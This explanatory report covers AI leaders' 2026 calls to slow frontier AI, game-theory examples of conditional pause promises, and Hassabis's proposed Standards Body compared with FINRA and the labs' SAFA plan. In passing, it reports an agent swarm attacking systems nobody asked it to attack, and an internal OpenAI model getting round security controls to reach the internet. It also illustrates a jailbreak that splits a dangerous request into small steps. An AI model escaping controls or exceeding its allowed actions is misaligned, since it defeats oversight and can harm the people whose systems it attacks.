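Hassabis is not known to have answered Trazzi at the time. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if everyone else would pause too, and he said he thought so. This was a real change from 2023, but it fell short of what Trazzi wanted because Hassabis was describing a policy he would personally support, and he didn't commit Google to anything.

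The next test came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about that summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei's plan had three steps:

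1. Each frontier lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

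Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, said that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Legg, slightly more reserved, told the Financial Times that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but that how to carry it out still needed serious discussion, according to 凤凰网科技. In the same report, Manyika said that the only race Google wanted to be in was the one to get the technology right.

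Both men were responding to something milder than a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training or technical progress. That made Hassabis's answer in September easier to give than his answer in January. The September answer was also less conditional, because Amodei wanted every lab to let in evaluators without waiting for an international agreement.

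Other technology executives disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. He again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, count Google DeepMind among three labs that pleaded for strict limits that day. This is generous to Google, because Hassabis only endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of their column,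 *AI leaders beg* (2026). Neither Hassabis nor Legg is known to have commented on Amodei's legislative plan.

### Two labs deciding whether to wait

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a conditional promise could work. Two labs each choose whether to wait for better safety methods or race to AGI, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the value of each outcome to the lab making the choice.

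| This lab's choice | The other lab waits | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The best outcome is for both to wait, because AGI then arrives safely and they share the benefits. The worst is to wait alone. Let *p* be the probability that the other lab waits. On average, the two choices are worth:

- Wait: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

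If *p* is the probability that the other lab waits, waiting is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ ½. So each lab should wait if it thinks the other is at least as likely to wait as to race. Two labs that badly want to be careful could still race because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

Now suppose that winning the race alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world economy. Racing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than waiting. Even a lab that is certain the other will wait does better by racing, so a promise to wait can't hold unless somebody enforces it.

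A penalty of more than 1 would be enough to deter racing if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than 2, and if they caught one in ten, more than 10. Governments that can't inspect well therefore need very heavy penalties, which they may be reluctant to impose on their own companies.

Even in the first case, waiting is harder to justify when there are more labs. Suppose one lab racing is enough to spoil the result for everybody, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting. With six rivals, the chance that all of them wait is about 53%, and waiting is just worthwhile. With seven, it is about 48%, and racing is the better choice. Zuckerberg's public refusal matters because, if Hassabis literally means every other developer, Meta alone can prevent his condition from being met. Hassabis could avoid this by naming the labs whose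 agreement he would need.

Hassabis's answer at Davos makes sense only in the first case, where a lab prefers waiting together to winning alone. Trazzi's strategy also depends on that case, because he hoped public promises would raise each lab's estimate of *p*. Amodei seems to think the second case applies to at least some developers. He wrote that the only way to get everyone to comply was to "mandate it in law".

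Lifland doesn't assume either case holds for China. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Zuckerberg and Huang would reject the example itself, since they don't think waiting together is better than letting each company set its own pace.

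### What would make a promise credible?

Three things would help a lab convince others that it will pause as promised: a defined trigger, a way to verify that everyone is complying, and a sacrifice it has already made. The table compares what Hassabis and Legg have said with what two rivals have said and done.

| Statement | Trigger | Verification | Cost already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every other developer pauses | None | None |
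| Hassabis, September 2026 | None of his own | Backs the direction of a plan that includes embedded evaluators | None announced |
| Legg, September 2026 | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, September to November 2026 | Each new model that advances the frontier | Embedded evaluators | Delayed training |
| OpenAI, September to November 2026 | Proposed thresholds for more powerful models | Outside assessors | Delayed a launch and some training |

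If every lab adopted the trigger in Hassabis's January answer and promised to stop once the others had stopped, they could all keep their promises without any of them stopping. One lab has to stop first, or they all need to stop together on an agreed date.

Treaties often solve this by taking effect once enough countries have ratified them, but a strict condition can block a treaty for decades. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the US and China, have not ratified it, so it has never come into force.

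Another kind of trigger for a slowdown depends on danger rather than other people's promises. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. Semafor reported that under Hassabis's July 2026 plan, the closest he came to this kind of trigger, labs could coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks.

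In 2023 Hassabis asked who would monitor a pause, which is still a good question. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer. With offices, access badges and company laptops, they could see whether a lab had quietly started a large training run. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Musk has suggested that labs review one another's new models for a week or two, because competitors have the knowledge to spot problems and a reason to report them. But neither method would reveal what a Chinese lab was doing unless China agreed to take part.

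When Huamani surveyed the industry on 16 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to embedded evaluators, but Huamani mentioned no such commitment from Google. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but found they fell short of what Altman had promised.

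Talk alone can mislead even in the first of the two cases. A lab that secretly plans to race gets 2 if the other waits and only 1 if the other races, so it has every reason to say that it will wait, just as an honest lab does. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990. Competitors learn much more when a lab takes a step that would be too great a sacrifice if it planned to race.

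Both of Google's main American rivals have delayed training or launching models. Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January 2027, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen safeguards. Lotz reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. The training delay is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had just had a serious security failure and might have stopped anyway.

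The delays estimated by Lifland's group are small. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued while AI progress sped up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

Google has not publicly announced that it delayed training a model for safety reasons. Restricting Gemini 4 Argon probably cost it some revenue, but a company can still use a restricted model to build the next one. Hassabis is no longer in charge of Gemini, so a promise to pause would have to come from Pichai to mean much.

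### Cheap talk, or help for governments?

Karpf distrusts companies that offer to set their own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf argues, the public should stop entrusting him with so much power.

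Google's interest is different because it has been behind. A slowdown could give it time to catch up or preserve its rivals' lead, depending on the rules. Either way, Hassabis could say that the direction was correct without giving anything up, and by the tests above his statements still don't commit him to anything. They could still be sincere, since someone who wanted a pause but couldn't get one might say the same things.

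The more favourable reading is that such statements make it easier for governments to act. If the heads of the leading labs have already said they would accept limits, a legislator who proposes some can point to this when accused of wrecking the industry. Trazzi hoped for this kind of effect, and so did the 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement first published in July. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Companies may also need the government's permission to slow down together, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

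A little evidence supports this reading. Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as a way to meet its commitments under that accord. On legislation, however, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported just after the September statements that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

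In October, Hassabis warned against regulating AI too early, which made this reading harder to apply to him. A legislator looking for support would want to know which laws he would accept. Amodei has now published a list, and Hassabis could say which items on it Google would support.

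## What would Hassabis's proposed standards body do, and what has come of it?

Hassabis proposed a Standards Body on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive. The proposal is the closest he has come to describing a law he would accept. The body would test the most capable AI models before release, at first with the companies' consent and later as a condition of entering the US market. AI companies would pay for most of it, and the federal government would supervise it. The Trump administration considered a similar plan, but that plan stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began setting up their own body, reportedly without government oversight. It is not known to have opened by early December.

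### What Washington was already doing

When Hassabis published his plan, the US government had spent six weeks improvising ways to handle dangerous models. This effort began with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, would use classified tests of models' skill at cyberattacks to decide which ones the scheme covered. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence.

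Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had put off signing a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The scheme was also narrow and would not have covered a model that could help somebody design a biological virus but was useless for hacking.

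On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took much harsher action, using its powers over exports to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. It later said that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued that other models already on the market carried the same risk.

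Two weeks later the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in early July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

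Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because the directive didn't apply to Americans, and an American criminal could exploit a gap in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could. Anthropic also had no published standard to meet, so it had to negotiate. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

### What the Standards Body would test

The Standards Body would first have to decide which models needed testing. Hassabis wants it to choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set threshold scores. A model that reached them would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Other developers would be exempt, so a university could publish a small language model without asking permission. The same thresholds would apply to foreign and open models.

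Testers would measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. They would also watch AI agents for deception and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Hassabis wants them to check that AI-generated images carry a digital watermark and that people can read the reasoning a model writes out. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details, protect themselves from hackers, vet key staff and fund enough safety research, but he does not propose making these practices compulsory.

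The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, replacing any that had become too easy. At first it would develop them in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer those and little else, which would make a high score weak evidence of the model's broader ability.

All this needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power, so Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent. Turing Award winners and other experts would sit alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

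### One model's month in review

Imagine that a lab wants to release a model called Kestrel on 31 March. Hassabis specifies only the 30-day limit, so the other dates here are just an illustration. In the voluntary stage, the review might go like this:

- **Before 1 March:** The lab trains Kestrel, finds that it scores above the frontier thresholds and lets its own engineers use it.
- **1 March:** The lab gives the Standards Body access. It could wait until 29 March if it liked, because Hassabis asks for review "up to 30 days before release".
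- **2 to 12 March:** Testers measure Kestrel's skill at hacking and biology. Government laboratories help with the parts that affect national security.
- **13 to 18 March:** Testers give Kestrel long tasks on a computer and watch for deception.
- **19 March:** One of them finds that Kestrel refuses a direct request for help with a dangerous virus, but gives useful advice if the user splits the request into small steps.
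- **20 to 30 March:** The lab retrains Kestrel. The testers try again, and the trick still works about one time in fifty.
- **31 March:** The lab can release Kestrel anyway.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the review as starting at least 30 days ahead. That would be a much stronger rule than Hassabis's wording, under which a lab could cooperate and still give the testers only two days.

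In the mandatory stage, Kestrel would need a pass before the lab could deploy it in the US. Without one, the lab would miss its release date, work on the problem and presumably resubmit the model. Hassabis doesn't explain how bad a result would count as a failure, whether a second review could take another 30 days or whether the lab could appeal. He also doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. These details would matter to a lab a month behind its competitors.

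Thirty days is also short for finding rare problems. If Kestrel tries to get round a restriction once in every 10,000 tasks on average, and testers give it *n* independent tasks, the chance that they see this at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

With 1,000 tasks the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. The testers would need roughly 30,000 tasks to reach 95%. If the public then gave Kestrel a million tasks a day, it would misbehave on about 100 of them. Even these odds assume that Kestrel behaves the same way in tests as with real users.

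### What would escape review

Hassabis's plan covers a model's release and almost nothing before it. The lab's engineers could use Kestrel for months to design its successor without telling the Standards Body, and could keep doing so even if Kestrel failed the body's tests. Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework has covered some large internal deployments since September 2025, so on this point the plan is weaker than the rules his company had already adopted.

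A lab whose model failed could also offer it abroad, since models would need to pass only to enter the US market. A foreign company could put an open model's weights online without setting up any service in the US, and Americans could download them within hours. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

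Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary", the only part of the plan that could directly affect training. He did not say who would decide on a slowdown or whether a lab could refuse.

The Standards Body would be very different from the CERN for AGI that he called his dream in January. At a shared laboratory, scientists would do the last steps of the research together and could stop when something worried them. The Standards Body would test a finished model for a few weeks while its owner built the next one, so companies would keep competing. But it would be much easier to set up, because no company would have to give up its models.

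### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. Fees from more than 3,000 member firms pay for most of its work. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so members can't simply leave if they dislike a decision.

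The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's new rules and can overturn its penalties, and a broker who loses at the SEC can go to a federal court. Without this supervision, FINRA would have trouble using its powers. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without oversight.

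Hassabis's proposal resembles this arrangement in its funding and supervision, but the work would be very different. FINRA mostly checks people's conduct against rules they already know, such as the ban on stealing from clients, while the Standards Body would have to predict what a new model might do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Kat Duffy and Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings think tank, warned in July 2026 that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a single test can't certify a system that keeps changing.

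They also pointed out that FINRA's examiners have never had to guard findings that matter to national security, but testers of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every lab's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could end up working for the intelligence agencies if it gave them too much control over its findings, but if it avoided sensitive tests, the US might first learn about a dangerous capability from an enemy.

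The number of members also matters. FINRA can lose one of its 3,000 firms with little effect. If five labs paid equal shares of the Standards Body's budget, one leaving during the voluntary stage would cut that budget by a fifth.

### Amodei's stronger version

In June, five weeks before Hassabis's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for a body closer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay.

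| | Hassabis's Standards Body | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those whose models reach benchmark thresholds | Those that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who tests | The body, with government laboratories and outside auditors | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps later the government |
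| When testing becomes compulsory | Once the tests have proved effective | Outside evaluation within six months of the law |
| What happens to a dangerous model | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| Use inside the company | Not covered | Developers include significant internal risks in a report every six months |

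Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says Amodei's agency could block a release "from Day 1". Anthropic is less definite in its framework, which offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter dangerous models and says they could start with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court before imposing a penalty.

Anthropic's threshold is based on computing power, so a lab knows before training whether the rules will apply. Hassabis's benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is closer to the danger itself, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Anthropic accepts that its threshold may have to change as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

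Amodei's agency would be better at catching the risks that Hassabis's plan misses, particularly those inside companies. But Congress would have to pass a law first, whereas labs could begin Hassabis's voluntary reviews by agreement. In a blueprint of 2 June, OpenAI instead proposed that Congress strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, and replace state AI laws with federal laws based on them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

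### The objections

The companies liked Hassabis's plan. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, also endorsed it, preferring it to direct government regulation. People are right to ask how strict a regulator would be when the firms it would police are this pleased with the plan.

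Much of the criticism is about money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared the plan to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Kahn found similar complaints about FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, looked at FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

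Hassabis proposes giving the board an independent majority. That would help, but FINRA's public governors already outnumber those from industry, and critics still think FINRA is too lenient. A better idea, from Nguyen and colleagues, is to keep AI companies' money out of standard-setting and let the companies pay only for shared testing equipment. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

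Smaller companies fear instead that certification would favor the big labs. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Google can afford a team of lawyers to take a model through certification far more easily than a start-up can. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups, but a start-up would lose that protection once it built a model good enough to compete with Google's.

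Bengio told reporters he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis wrote only that compulsory testing "could quickly follow". The history of the American electricity grid suggests that it might not follow quickly. Power companies set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a huge blackout. Its standards became compulsory almost forty years later, in 2007, after another blackout had cut power to about 50 million people and Congress had passed a law.

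China would have little reason to obey an American regulator. Hassabis's plan relies on the appeal of the US market, and Kahn notes that many countries already follow the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on medicines. The plan could work for a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it would do nothing about a model that a government built for its own army, not for sale.

Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for. The June directive against Anthropic probably made them more reluctant, because allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own computer systems suddenly lost access to it.

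Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. In Hassabis's defence, a body that had to judge those issues too would be slower and more political, and other institutions can deal with them. But somebody would still have to decide whether it was acceptable for Kestrel to give dangerous advice one time in fifty, and Hassabis did not reserve a board seat for the general public.

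### From the White House to SAFA

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. It got as far as a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

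Zuckerberg and Huang had both publicly questioned new AI rules. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 李 blames the delay on their opposition. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

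The three labs were already talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

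On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The labs were considering well-connected people to run the standards body, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The labs had not yet formally contacted everyone on the list. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

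The table compares Hassabis's essay with what journalists reported about SAFA that month.

| | Hassabis's essay | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Federal government | None |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Which models | Those above the body's benchmarks, whoever makes them | Those above SAFA's benchmarks; probably not Meta's or many open models at first |
| Who tests | The body itself, with government laboratories | Outside testers; SAFA may also run tests |
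| Review before release | Up to 30 days | Standards for testing, but no reported time limit |
| If a model fails | Eventually, no deployment in the US | No enforcement powers reported |
| After release | Labs and the body fix critical weaknesses | Rules for reporting safety incidents |
| Auditors | The body encourages them | SAFA certifies them |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not reported |

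SAFA's plan is more specific about auditors and incidents than the essay is. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into definite standards, which could prevent arguments like the one over when Google should have published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models. CAISI's director had also left in July after about three months in the job. But the group had not decided how to divide the work between SAFA and CAISI.

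The labs based SAFA on FINRA, Stan writes, but left out the features that give FINRA its power. Brokers have to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. Without either feature, SAFA is closer to a trade association with a rule book, and the labs already have one in the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

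SAFA could gain some power through contracts in which each lab promises to keep a failed model off the market and to pay a heavy penalty if it breaks that promise. Competition law would again be an obstacle. The SEC's supervision largely protects FINRA from competition lawsuits, so the labs may need the government's involvement even though the contracts are meant to work without it.

The labs still have time to meet their target of early 2027. Hassabis had hoped for a federally supervised body by the end of 2026, but that now looks very unlikely. Meanwhile, OpenAI has made its own agreements with four outside assessors. If other labs do the same, each company will be choosing its own examiners, and SAFA will have to persuade them to accept the same ones.
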